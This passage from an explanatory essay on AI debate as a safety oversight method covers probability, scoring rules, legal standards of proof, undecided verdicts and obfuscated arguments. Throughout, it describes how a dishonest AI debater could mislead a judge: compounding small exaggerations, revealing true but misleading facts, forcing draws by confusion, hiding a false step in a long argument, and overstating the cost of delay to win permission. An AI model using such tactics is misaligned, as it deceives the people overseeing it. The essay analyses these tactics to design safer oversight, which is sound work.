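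The change also protects a debater who knows that an argument is wrong but not where. Suppose Bob's case requires that the heater ran all evening and that its tank was still full at midnight. Alice knows that nobody refilled the tank, so these claims cannot both be true, but she doesn't know which is false. If she gives each a probability of 50%, the judge may multiply them and conclude that Bob has a 25% chance of being right about both. Under the rule, she assigns 50% to the first claim and 0% to the second if the first is true, and the judge correctly concludes that Bob's case fails.

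Conditional questions become harder to answer as the facts accumulate. For the tenth, a judge has to estimate how often something happens in fires that share the first nine facts, and perhaps no such fire has ever occurred. A complete account of ten yes-or-no facts also requires ten probabilities for each possible cause if the facts are independent, but 1,023 if any of them may depend on any others.

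People often assume independence until they have a reason not to. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this habit in mathematics, where it produces estimates that later arguments can revise. For example, the default estimate of the average of a product is the product of the averages, and anyone who knows of a correlation between the factors can correct it.

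Prime numbers show how such corrections work. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If a number and the number two above it were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 1 time in 196. Someone then points out that large primes are odd, and that if one of the two numbers is odd, so is the other, which raises the estimate to 1 in 98. Someone else points out that at least one of the two numbers is more likely to be a multiple of 3 than if they were independent, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 131. Each argument improves the estimate, but none proves that any particular pair is prime.

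In a debate, this default would have the judge multiply the ratios for the burns and the beam unless Bob explained why they overlap. If he pointed out that the same heat caused both, the judge would revise the estimate. Without a default, Alice might have to prove that every pair of facts is independent before she could use any of them.

But the default favours a debater who lists many overlapping facts, because the opponent has to find every overlap. The default also needs a rule for deciding which corrections to accept. Christiano, Neyman and Xu left this problem open. They described properties that a general method for making such estimates should have, found that no existing candidate had them all, and asked whether any method could accept the sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

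### Many small exaggerations

Even when the facts are independent, errors too small to notice in any one likelihood ratio can together decide the verdict. If Alice offers ten facts and overstates each ratio by 30%, she inflates the odds by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8.

In the extreme case, none of the ten facts is evidence of anything. Each has a true ratio of 1, but Alice says 1.3. If the panel and the heater were equally likely at first, the judge should still give the panel 50%, but a judge who uses Alice's figures will give it 93%. If Bob spends the entire debate proving that one of her ratios should be 1, the probability falls only to 91%.

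Bob would also find that proof difficult. Suppose Alice says that a certain scorch mark appears in 13% of panel fires and 10% of heater fires, when the true figure is 10% for both. An investigator would need well over a thousand records of each kind of fire to detect the difference reliably.

Honest errors are less dangerous because they tend to go in both directions. If Alice overstated five ratios by 30% and understated the other five by the same factor, the errors would cancel. A dishonest debater can choose errors that don't cancel. Irving and colleagues noticed the same problem in debates about simulations with random steps. A dishonest debater could choose the chance events so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely improbable. They suggested that the opponent might expose this by finding an overall measurement that changes implausibly, but they doubted that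 such a measurement always exists.

If a judge ruled against Alice for one proven exaggeration, an honest debater who estimated ten ratios could lose the same way, since they would almost certainly get one slightly wrong. The rule that a debater loses on the first falsehood has the same drawback.

Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which overall answer is better. Bob can use it to attack the ten facts as a group instead of having to find the worst of Alice's ratios. He might accept that the facts are all true, argue that an ordinary heater fire would also produce facts like these, and show the judge ten equally unremarkable facts about the dock.

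Bob would do better still to present his own case. In the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues often saw a dishonest debater break a problem down in a misleading way and then make individually true claims within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's framework than when they set out their own. If the judge sees only Alice's ten ratios, the debate is about whether each is a little too high. If Bob supplies his own, the judge can at least see that the two sides disagree about all ten, but still needs some way to tell whether the ten considerations are weak evidence or no evidence at all.

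### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Debaters also need a reason to state probabilities honestly. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. Suppose Alice says 98% and Bob says 99.99%. A judge who picks the answer closer to the truth will pick Bob whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to win would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

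Their solution is a proper scoring rule, which scores stated probabilities so that debaters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. They used a logarithmic rule and trained debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. A debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is 0, and a debater who gave that outcome almost no chance scores very low.

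| Outcome | Chance | Alice's score | Bob's score | Alice's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | 5.298 |

Alice's expected lead is 0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298, or about 0.086 nats, the unit for scores in natural logarithms. Over 100 such claims, she can expect to fall behind by about 2 nats in total on the 98 true ones and gain about 10.6 on the two false ones.

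The same holds for any probability. If a claim has a chance *p* of being true and a debater states *q*, the expected score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

This changes with *q* at the rate *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *q* is above *p*. The debater therefore does best by stating *p*.

Irving and colleagues considered graded rewards in 2018 for a related reason. A player who is losing at Go may start a large fight, which worsens the expected margin but raises the chance of a win. A losing debater may likewise try a misleading argument, since a bad defeat counts the same as a narrow one. If the judge could give any score between −1 and 1, the debater would have no reason to take a gamble that lowered its average score. They noted that graded scoring requires more information from the judge.

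Proper scoring rewards honesty on average, but it can take many claims for the advantage to show. In a batch of 50 independent claims that each have a 98% chance of being true, there is a 36% chance that all of them are true. Bob's exaggeration would then score better than honesty, and training on that batch alone would favour it.

The rule also requires somebody to find out whether the claim was true. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but nobody may ever learn how the warehouse fire started. If the developers score debaters against the judge's verdict instead, the best strategy is to predict that verdict. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% probability that the panel started the fire, but the judge names the panel in 80% of such debates. A debater then does best by saying 80%. Proper scoring stops debaters from exaggerating beyond what the judge will accept, but it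 does not correct the judge's errors.

### Which facts the debaters reveal

A judge can correctly weigh every fact the debaters present and still reach the wrong answer if they have time to mention only some of the relevant facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this problem in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* using a simplified model called feature debate.

The question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1, such as a probability, which depends on features of the world. Both debaters know all the features. They each state an answer and then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The model leaves out lying because the judge can check a feature and punish a debater who misreports it. The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly. Each debater's reward is how much closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate than their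 opponent's answer is.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the best strategy for both debaters is to give the correct answer. Either debater could reveal every relevant feature alone, so neither can gain by hiding one. This guarantee fails if the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, and for some questions the debate can end with the greatest possible error.

Suppose a building is safe only if all eleven of its sprinklers work, and the debate has ten rounds. All eleven do work, but the honest debater can show the judge only ten of them. The opponent spends ten turns on irrelevant facts. A judge who began by thinking that sprinklers hardly ever work will still be nearly certain that the last one is broken and that the building is unsafe.

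Other questions leave the judge undecided until the end. Imagine a light with eleven switches that is on only if an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge learns nothing about the light from seeing ten of them, because the eleventh can always reverse the result. In a ten-round debate, either debater can keep the judge at 50% by not revealing any switches, so both do best by answering 50%, which is always 50 percentage points from the truth. If the judge instead believes that switches are nearly always down, each switch that turns out to be up swings the judge from near-certainty that the light is on to near-certainty that it is off, or back again.

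A debater can also waste an opponent's turns by revealing a true but misleading fact. Suppose Bob reveals that the warehouse's mains electricity was off that night, which seems to rule out the panel. Alice then has to use a turn to reveal that a generator was supplying it. The two facts cancel out, and the judge is no wiser. Explaining the generator might take Alice three turns, while Bob used only one.

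Independent evidence avoids some of these problems. Kovařík and Carey think that independence is often a reasonable approximation when people weigh pros and cons, such as when choosing a car, and a particularly good one when the evidence is different people's answers to a questionnaire. In this version of the model, each fact adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, and each debater reveals the strongest facts on their own side. The order of speaking doesn't matter, and both debaters have the same single best answer.

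That answer can still be wrong. Suppose ten independent facts each double the panel's odds, and three others each multiply the heater's odds by four. In a three-round debate, Alice's three facts raise the panel's odds by a factor of 8 and Bob's three raise the heater's by 64, so the judge concludes that the heater is 8 times as likely. But all thirteen facts together make the panel 16 times as likely, since ten doublings come to 1,024, which is 16 times 64. The debate favours the side with a few strong facts over the side with many weaker ones.

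The judge wrongly treats the six facts as a random selection, although each debater chose the best ones available. A judge who knows how many facts exist can at least work out how far the result might be from the truth. Here seven facts remain unrevealed, and because Alice revealed her strongest first, none of them can more than double the panel's odds. Seven doublings would turn odds of 8 to 1 for the heater into 16 to 1 for the panel, so the judge can see that three rounds were not enough.

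Kovařík and Carey also show that a debate can be nearly right when the facts not yet revealed matter little. In one version, the debaters reveal each feature one binary digit at a time, much as someone might learn a person's city before their street. Suppose the answer can vary by at most *L*, and the first feature accounts for at most half of this, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on. After *N* rounds, the error is at most *L* divided by 2 to the power √*N*, with the square root rounded down. Nine rounds therefore guarantee an error of no more than *L*/8, even if the answer depends on thousands of features.

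They also suggest testing a debate by changing who speaks first. If this makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from reliable. A small difference is weaker evidence that the debate is reliable, because order also made no difference in the case of the thirteen facts.

The model leaves out a large part of real argument because its debaters can only reveal basic facts. Alice, for example, cannot say that the burns matter more than the smell and have Bob dispute it. Kovařík and Carey regard such high-level claims as critical to the success of debate, because a debater can commit to one early and an opponent can later show that it conflicts with the facts. They suggest modelling the claims with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts depend on which, with a probability for each connection, but they warn that such networks are hard to obtain and require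 a lot of computation.

### Where the numbers come from

Critics can fairly object that judges don't have the numbers this arithmetic needs. Nobody records how often workers smell kerosene before fires that start at electrical panels. A judge who says the ratio is 1/4 may be making a guess look more precise than it is.

An expert may know the number from experience without being able to defend it. Barnes told Filan that debate is bad at checking knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb worked on all the examples I have seen". A debater could in principle state how well the rule worked on each half of the examples, and the opponent could challenge one half, but in practice neither will remember, because an efficient learner keeps the rule and throws away the details. A fire investigator's sense that deep burns point to the origin of a fire may be knowledge of this kind.

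Records would help, but debating them takes time. Irving and colleagues observed that even a simple average over a large collection requires repeated halving, as the long sum did. The debaters must also describe each group of records in terms the judge understands and calculate its statistics.

Small differences between probabilities also cause trouble. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics problems, the two sides' answers to the smallest sub-questions were very close, with the largest disagreement between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

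One reply is that the debaters, rather than the judge, can propose the numbers. The judge then decides which proposal is better supported, as with any other claim. This helps if one proposal is clearly absurd, but it helps less if Alice says 1/4 and Bob says 1/8.

The judge may also need only a comparison, not an exact figure. Together, the burns and the inspection multiply the panel's odds by six. If the two causes were equally likely at first, the panel remains more likely unless the smell is more than six times as probable in a heater fire as in a panel fire, so Alice and Bob can focus on whether it is. If there were often open cans of kerosene at the dock, the smell would be nearly as common before a panel fire as before a heater fire, and the ratio would be far below six. If the worker had never smelled kerosene there before, the ratio might be above six.

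Even without numbers, a judge can use the theory to see what would make an argument stronger or weaker. A search of the heater is better evidence the more likely it was to find a fault, and a second fact adds less the more it overlaps with the first.

Even without using numbers, a judge who hears the three facts and names the panel is treating the smell as weaker than the burns and the inspection combined, given some view of how likely each cause was at the start. Writing the ratios down lets Bob see which of them to attack. It also reveals assumptions the judge might overlook, such as the even starting odds. If panels start three times as many warehouse fires as heaters do, the same evidence gives the panel odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82.

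None of these replies makes a guess precise, so the judge should carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation. Suppose the burns have a ratio between 2 and 4, the inspection between 1.5 and 2.5, and the smell between 1/6 and 1/3. With even odds at the start, the least favourable figures for Alice give the panel a probability of 0.33, and the most favourable give 0.77.

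## How much support is enough, and when to give no verdict

With even starting odds, the three facts about the fire give a probability of 0.60 that the panel caused it. The judge still has to decide whether that is enough to name the panel as the cause. Courts face this problem whenever the evidence is incomplete, so they adopt a standard of proof, a rule about how strong the evidence for a claim must be before the court accepts it.

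### Three legal standards

In most civil cases, American courts accept a claim on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than false. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. An intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies to some decisions with serious consequences, such as ending a parent's rights over a child. Evidence that meets one standard can fail a stricter one. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, but the victims' families later won a civil case against him over the same killings.

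Courts mostly decline to put numbers on the two higher standards, and some won't define the highest, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) quote the US Supreme Court's view that explaining reasonable doubt does not usually make it clearer to jurors, and a later ruling that Illinois tells its trial judges not to explain it. Other judges say that jurors must be "firmly convinced" of guilt, according to the Congressional Research Service.

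Scholars who apply probability theory to the law are more willing to give figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) suggests a probability above 0.5 for preponderance, about 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and above 0.95 for reasonable doubt. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, whose average answers for the same three standards were 54%, 73% and 90%. But when a federal judge in New York polled the ten judges of his district in the 1970s, their figures for reasonable doubt ranged from 76% to 95%. By any of these figures, the case for the panel meets the preponderance standard and fails the other two.

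Stating the standard of proof as a number may also change verdicts more reliably than rewording it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes three studies of mock trials in which the standard was reworded, and the verdicts changed in only one. When researchers instead told mock jurors to require 51%, 71% or 91% certainty, the higher figures led to more acquittals. This is a reason to give a debate judge a numerical standard, but it helps only if the judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right.

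### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short of the standard. Lawyers divide it into two burdens. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on a point before the court will consider that point. A party with the burden of persuasion loses the point if the evidence as a whole doesn't meet the standard.

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, turned these ideas into a computer program. Dung's framework gives every argument the same treatment, whoever made it and whatever is at stake. Carneades instead assigns a standard to each statement. An argument counts only if all its premises hold, and the program offers three standards for deciding whether the arguments that count are enough:

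- **Scintilla of evidence:** at least one argument supports the statement.
- **Best argument:** one argument for the statement is stronger than every argument against it.
- **Dialectical validity:** at least one argument supports the statement and none opposes it.

In the warehouse case, a judge can accept both theories if the standard is a scintilla of evidence, but neither if it is dialectical validity. Under the best-argument standard, the verdict depends on which argument is strongest, and in Carneades the judge ranks the arguments. Carneades also compares arguments one at a time, so two weaker arguments can't jointly defeat a stronger one. The same is true of the rankings added to Dung's framework.

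The program is more useful for keeping track of burdens. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a murder trial. The defence admits a deliberate killing, which is enough to support the charge until somebody raises an exception. A witness then says the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. This meets the defence's burden of production for self-defence, and the charge no longer stands. The prosecution calls a second witness, who says the defendant had time to run away. If neither witness is more convincing, the result depends on the burden of persuasion. The prosecution loses in a criminal trial because it has to disprove self-defence, but in a civil case about the same killing the defendant loses, because the defendant has to prove it.

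Carneades also offers a way to stop debaters from stalling with critical questions. Suppose Alice relies on Rivera, the fire investigator. In Carneades, some questions about an expert concern assumptions, which hold until somebody questions them, and others concern exceptions, which the questioner has to prove. If Bob asks what evidence Rivera's opinion rests on, Alice must answer. If he suggests that Rivera is dishonest, he must produce evidence, because it is easier to find one example of dishonesty than to prove there has never been any. In general, the burden should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence, so if only Alice can find out who employs Rivera, she should have to answer that question.

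Gordon and colleagues did not claim that their three standards match the legal ones, and they left reasonable doubt to future research. They mention one suggestion, which is to count an argument as stronger only if it is much stronger. Somebody would still have to set the threshold for "much stronger."

### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

Decision theory sets the threshold by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pR*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which means when

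*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the preponderance standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* notes that scholars have used Blackstone's ratio to put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 0.90.

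Suppose the warehouse's owner will sue the panel's manufacturer if the judge names the panel, and a mistaken accusation would be four times as harmful as a mistaken failure to accuse. The threshold for naming the panel is then 4/5, or 0.8. At a probability of 0.60, naming the panel has an expected harm of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, while not naming it has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The panel theory meets the preponderance standard but not this higher threshold. If the same harms apply to accusing the heater's manufacturer, the heater theory also falls short, at 0.40, and the judge should name neither.

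A stricter threshold can sometimes make the judge's task easier. When the judge allowed for uncertainty in the likelihood ratios, the probability of the panel theory could have been anywhere from 0.33 to 0.77. Under the preponderance standard, the verdict would depend on which guesses the judge preferred. With a threshold of 0.8, the panel theory fails whichever guesses the judge uses.

An AI system's claim that an action is safe will often need a much higher probability. If wrongly letting a system delete some files would be 99 times as bad as wrongly stopping it, the threshold is 0.99. A debater who convinces the judge that the deletion is probably safe has won the argument, but the judge still shouldn't allow the deletion. If a judge approved actions that each had a 0.95 probability of being safe, about 50 in every 1,000 would be harmful. Barnes and Christiano doubted that judges could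 reach 99% confidence in their physics debates, so a judge who applied the 0.99 threshold strictly might approve very little.

Another solution is to make mistakes less harmful. If the operators back up the files, a wrong deletion might do only four times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which would lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.8. The judge could then approve the deletion on weaker evidence, even though it is no more likely to be right. Because the threshold depends on these harms, the debaters have to argue about them as well as about probabilities. An AI system arguing for permission has a reason to exaggerate the harm of a delay, and the judge should examine that claim as carefully as the claim that the action is safe.

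How many mistakes of each kind a judge makes depends on the evidence as well as the threshold. If courts convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9, and their probabilities are accurate, at most 10% of convictions should be wrong, but the number of guilty people who go free depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that come to trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a threshold of 0.5 minimizes the expected number of mistakes overall. Anyone who sets a higher threshold accepts more mistakes in total in order to avoid the worst ones.

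Some philosophers also deny that a high probability is always enough. In a well-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Any spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, so under the preponderance standard the organisers could successfully sue every one of them, including the 499 who paid. Most people think this would be wrong. Defenders of thresholds can reply that witnesses are often unreliable too, and that courts might make fewer mistakes if they trusted statistics more.

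A similar problem could arise in a safety check. Suppose 99.5% of an AI system's past deletions were harmless. That figure alone would meet a threshold of 0.99 before anybody had looked at the files. A judge who relied on it would approve every deletion, including the harmful ones, and neither debater would gain anything by examining the files. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should also require reasonably complete evidence, meaning what a conscientious investigation would be expected to find. A debate judge could likewise refuse to approve a deletion until somebody had checked the files.

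### Evidence the judge might be better off not hearing

Courts also control which evidence reaches the people who decide the facts. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which means that any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough.

A court may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, unfairly prejudicing it or wasting its time substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Photographs of a worker's injuries might help a little to show where the fire was hottest, but they might also make jurors eager to blame somebody. A court may also exclude evidence because it is repetitive, and this could keep a jury from counting both the burns and the collapsed roof beam.

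Rules of evidence exist mostly because jurors make mistakes. A perfect reasoner with unlimited time would not need them. Debate judges make mistakes too, so people interested in AI safety have suggested borrowing from evidence law, either by training debaters not to use certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

Excluding evidence can change a verdict without adding any information about what happened. Suppose a mediator excludes the smell of kerosene because people often misidentify smells. The burns and the inspection then give the panel odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.8. The judge would name the panel because Bob had lost his only evidence. If the witness is unreliable, Bob's evidence should count for less, but the judge can allow for that by moving its likelihood ratio closer to 1 instead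 of excluding it.

A mediator also has to be better than the debate judge at recognising misleading evidence. In a jury trial, the trial judge can exclude such evidence before the jury hears it. In a debate about a subject that no person fully understands, a human mediator may be as easily misled as the debate judge. A powerful AI mediator can decide the debate by removing one side's evidence, and it has no opponent to expose its mistakes.

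The rules of evidence may not transfer well to AI debate either. Some protect interests other than accuracy, such as confidentiality between lawyers and clients, and the rest reflect beliefs about human jurors that may be wrong or may not apply to AI judges. For example, the judge model in the Google DeepMind experiment favoured long critiques, and length is a minor concern in evidence law.

Limits on length, repetition and late arguments are probably worth having, because a mediator can enforce them without deciding which side is right. Excluding evidence because of its content is riskier, since an opponent can often explain why the evidence is misleading, which leaves the judge better informed. Exclusion makes more sense where experiments have shown that a particular kind of argument misleads judges even after a good reply.

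### Leaving a debate undecided

A judge who finds that neither answer meets the standard can decline to choose. Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham included this option in a 2023 design for debate at Anthropic and New York University. As the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains, a debate can end undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing argument. They mainly wanted to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. If the judge must always pick a side, a debater can win with such an argument because the other side can't refute it.

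Bowman gave a further reason in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted people to be able to trust the answers they got, even if they got fewer of them. An AI system might suggest molecules for treating a new disease, for example, but a tentative suggestion that nobody can check would be of little use. Under his design, the judge can stay at 50–50 even when one debater has argued much better, if that debater's reasons for the answer aren't fully satisfactory.

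The judge has two protections against a false answer. A dishonest debater has to make a case that seems complete, and an opponent looks for faults in it. Bowman thought the two protections overlapped but wanted both, because relying on the judge to spot every gap would expect too much of human reasoning. The protections don't prevent every mistake. In a study with human debaters and judges, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

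The option of giving no verdict also makes an honest debater's task harder, since being more convincing than a liar is no longer enough. This drawback may outweigh the benefits when single mistakes do little harm and developers care mainly about how often the judge is right. Anthropic's first experiments with this design made the judge pick one of two answers. The option is more valuable in a safety check, where one wrong approval could be disastrous.

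In training, undecided debates can leave the debaters with nothing to learn from. In Bowman's design, the reward depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, the debater defending it receives a small reward and the opponent a small penalty. At 50–50, both receive nothing, even if one argued much better. Developers could avoid this by separating the reward from the verdict. If the judge assigns a 0.60 probability that the panel was the cause, Alice can receive a small reward for making the better case, while the warehouse owner is told only that the cause is undecided.

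Much of the harm from giving no verdict falls on the people who wanted an answer. The owner may have to replace both the panel and the heater, or repair one and risk another fire. In the safety check, leaving the question undecided usually means that the AI system is not allowed to act, so whoever needed the files deleted has to wait. The harm is also uneven, because the hardest questions are the most likely to remain undecided. Bowman acknowledged that his design cannot help if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, and the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* accepts that some questions may take extremely large resources to resolve or be impossible to resolve.

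### Scoring a debate that nobody wins

Vojtěch Kovařík argued that penalising both debaters to discourage undecided debates would defeat the purpose of debate. In his example, which *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

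Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the debater has a 50% chance of winning by staying silent, so silence is worth 0 on average. Mentioning the flaw creates a 10% chance that the judge becomes confused and the debate ends undecided. In the other 90% of cases, the debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%. Overall, a debater who mentions the flaw wins 49.5% of the time and loses 40.5%.

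If an undecided debate counts as a draw worth 0 to both, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.495 − 0.405 = 0.09, so the debater should mention it. If it counts as a loss for both, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so the debater should keep quiet, and the judge would never hear about a fatal flaw. The margin is small and depends on how one reads the example. If the 5% were an increase in the overall chance of winning after allowing for confusion, the debater should mention the flaw under either rule.

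Kovařík's objection is nevertheless right in general. When both debaters lose from an undecided debate, both benefit from avoiding anything that might confuse the judge, including true objections. Rewarding both for good proposals creates a similar problem, because each may gain by overlooking the other's faults. Irving and colleagues' proposed game is zero-sum, so the debaters have no joint reward to protect. Demski's scoring isn't zero-sum, but he accepted that penalising unclear debates could discourage honest objections.

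Scoring undecided debates as draws creates a different temptation, which is to confuse the judge. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a dishonest debater with a 30% chance of winning averages −0.4 and would do better by forcing a draw. An honest opponent who could have won then loses the reward, and the people who asked the question get no answer.

A safety check could use the burden of proof to settle undecided debates. If the system proposing an action must show that the action is safe, an undecided debate counts as a win for the critic and a loss for the proposer, so the scoring is still zero-sum. In Kovařík's example, a critic who mentions the flaw now has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, so the risk of confusing the judge no longer discourages the objection. But the critic also gains by inventing confusing objections to safe actions. This harms the people who needed those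 actions, which may be acceptable if they can wait or ask somebody else to check, but not if the action is urgent.

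## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bowman and Lanham let debates end undecided mainly because of obfuscated arguments. In the long-sum example, Bob could trace Alice's error to a single entry because he could work out every sub-total. In an obfuscated argument, each step looks probable on its own, and neither debater can tell which one is false.

Barnes and Christiano found this problem when they tested debate with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that the honest one could answer only by saying that every step had a small chance of being wrong. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains an error somewhere. In either case, the side making the argument says an error is unlikely and the other side says one is likely. Any step the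 judge checks will be right in the honest argument, and almost always right in the dishonest one.

### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that it does.

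Bob, who is honest, reports the result of such a test and proves in two steps that the test is reliable. He shows that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it says a number isn't prime. Alice also argues in two steps. She picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all.

At least one of Alice's steps is false, but Bob can't reliably say which unless he can factor the number. Alice can reply that one of his steps must be false too, although she doesn't know which. If the debaters keep splitting her argument, they will reach a small range of numbers that Alice says contains no factor, and Bob can say only that it very probably contains none.

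Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might convince the judge that an error in a proof about a primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge could also learn to distrust any argument in which a debater divides up a huge range of numbers and claims to have found nothing. Other cases are less clear, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

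### Being 99% sure of every step

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a judge who is right to believe any single step would still be wrong to believe the conclusion. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion would have about a 90% chance, so the judge needs to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

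Checking a few steps of a long argument helps little. If exactly one of 100 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano thought that dishonest debaters could make obfuscated arguments about every physics question they had studied. They drew some of these arguments, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, as trees with each claim above the smaller claims that supported it. Near the top of each tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking at every claim.

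Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two trees had about 30 claims each when they were less than half complete. The two sides differed by at most about four percentage points on the smallest claims, so an ordinary misjudgement could easily decide the debate.

The trees show that the problem can arise in ordinary physics, but not how often it does. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The researchers were also less sure that the tactic matters in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can use ambiguity or change the subject instead.

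### When finding no flaw is evidence

The school-debate rule, Christiano's rule and Dung's framework all give an argument credit for surviving objections. An obfuscated argument can do well under all three if a successful objection has to name the false step.

Finding no flaw is good evidence that an argument is sound only if somebody would probably have found one. Let *h* be the chance that Bob would find a flaw if the argument had one. If the argument is sound, an honest Bob finds nothing. If it is flawed, he finds nothing with probability 1 − *h*. His failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of

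1 / (1 − *h*)

in favour of the argument. If *h* is 0.95, the ratio is 20, as it was when engineers took the heater apart. If *h* is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.1, as it was when a caretaker glanced at it. A judge who began at 50% should end at 95% in the first case and 53% in the second.

The judge therefore needs some idea of *h*, which Bob may be unable to provide. Suppose Alice reconstructs in 100 steps how the fire spread from the panel. Bob has studied hundreds of fires and feels that her approach is messy and likely to hide mistakes. He may be right, but a rule of thumb learned from experience is hard to defend in a debate. If the judge accepts his suspicion without asking for reasons, a dishonest debater can claim the same suspicion about a sound argument.

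Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more claims than they can support with an argument that a layperson could check to the same confidence. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of experience. An argument that avoids these concepts is longer and doesn't resemble the way the experts reached their conclusion, so their experience may be little help in finding an error in it.

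### Test questions with known answers

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing their arguments out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. One debater writes down every step, the other points to a false one, and the judge checks only that step.

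*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains its main limitation. An AI system may answer a question quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, but the same reasoning may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Recursion would let the debaters skip writing out the parts they don't dispute, but it also lets Alice claim to know the answers to sub-questions that neither debater can answer.

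The post suggests a way for Bob to expose this bluff. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob chose the primes, so he knows the answer. If the copy confidently answers wrong, he has shown that Alice claims knowledge she doesn't have. Such tests could also help the judge estimate *h*, because debaters who fail them would probably miss a flaw in the real argument.

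For this to work, Bob must produce questions that he can answer and that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. The post describes a kind of cryptographic puzzle for which even one solved example is hard to produce. A reader pointed out that the copy of Alice could simply say "I don't know". The reply accepted that this would count against her only if the test question and the real one were known to be similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to define this similarity usefully.

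Another reader hoped that obfuscated arguments would be possible only in special circumstances, since the chance of error has to be spread thinly over many steps. The reply was that weaker versions are common. For example, if asked for the best sprinkler system design, Alice can offer the best one she has found while knowing that more work would produce a better one. In such cases, giving Bob more time will often reveal the problem. Factoring is harder because a debater can search for a very long time and find nothing.

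### Arguments that survive mistakes

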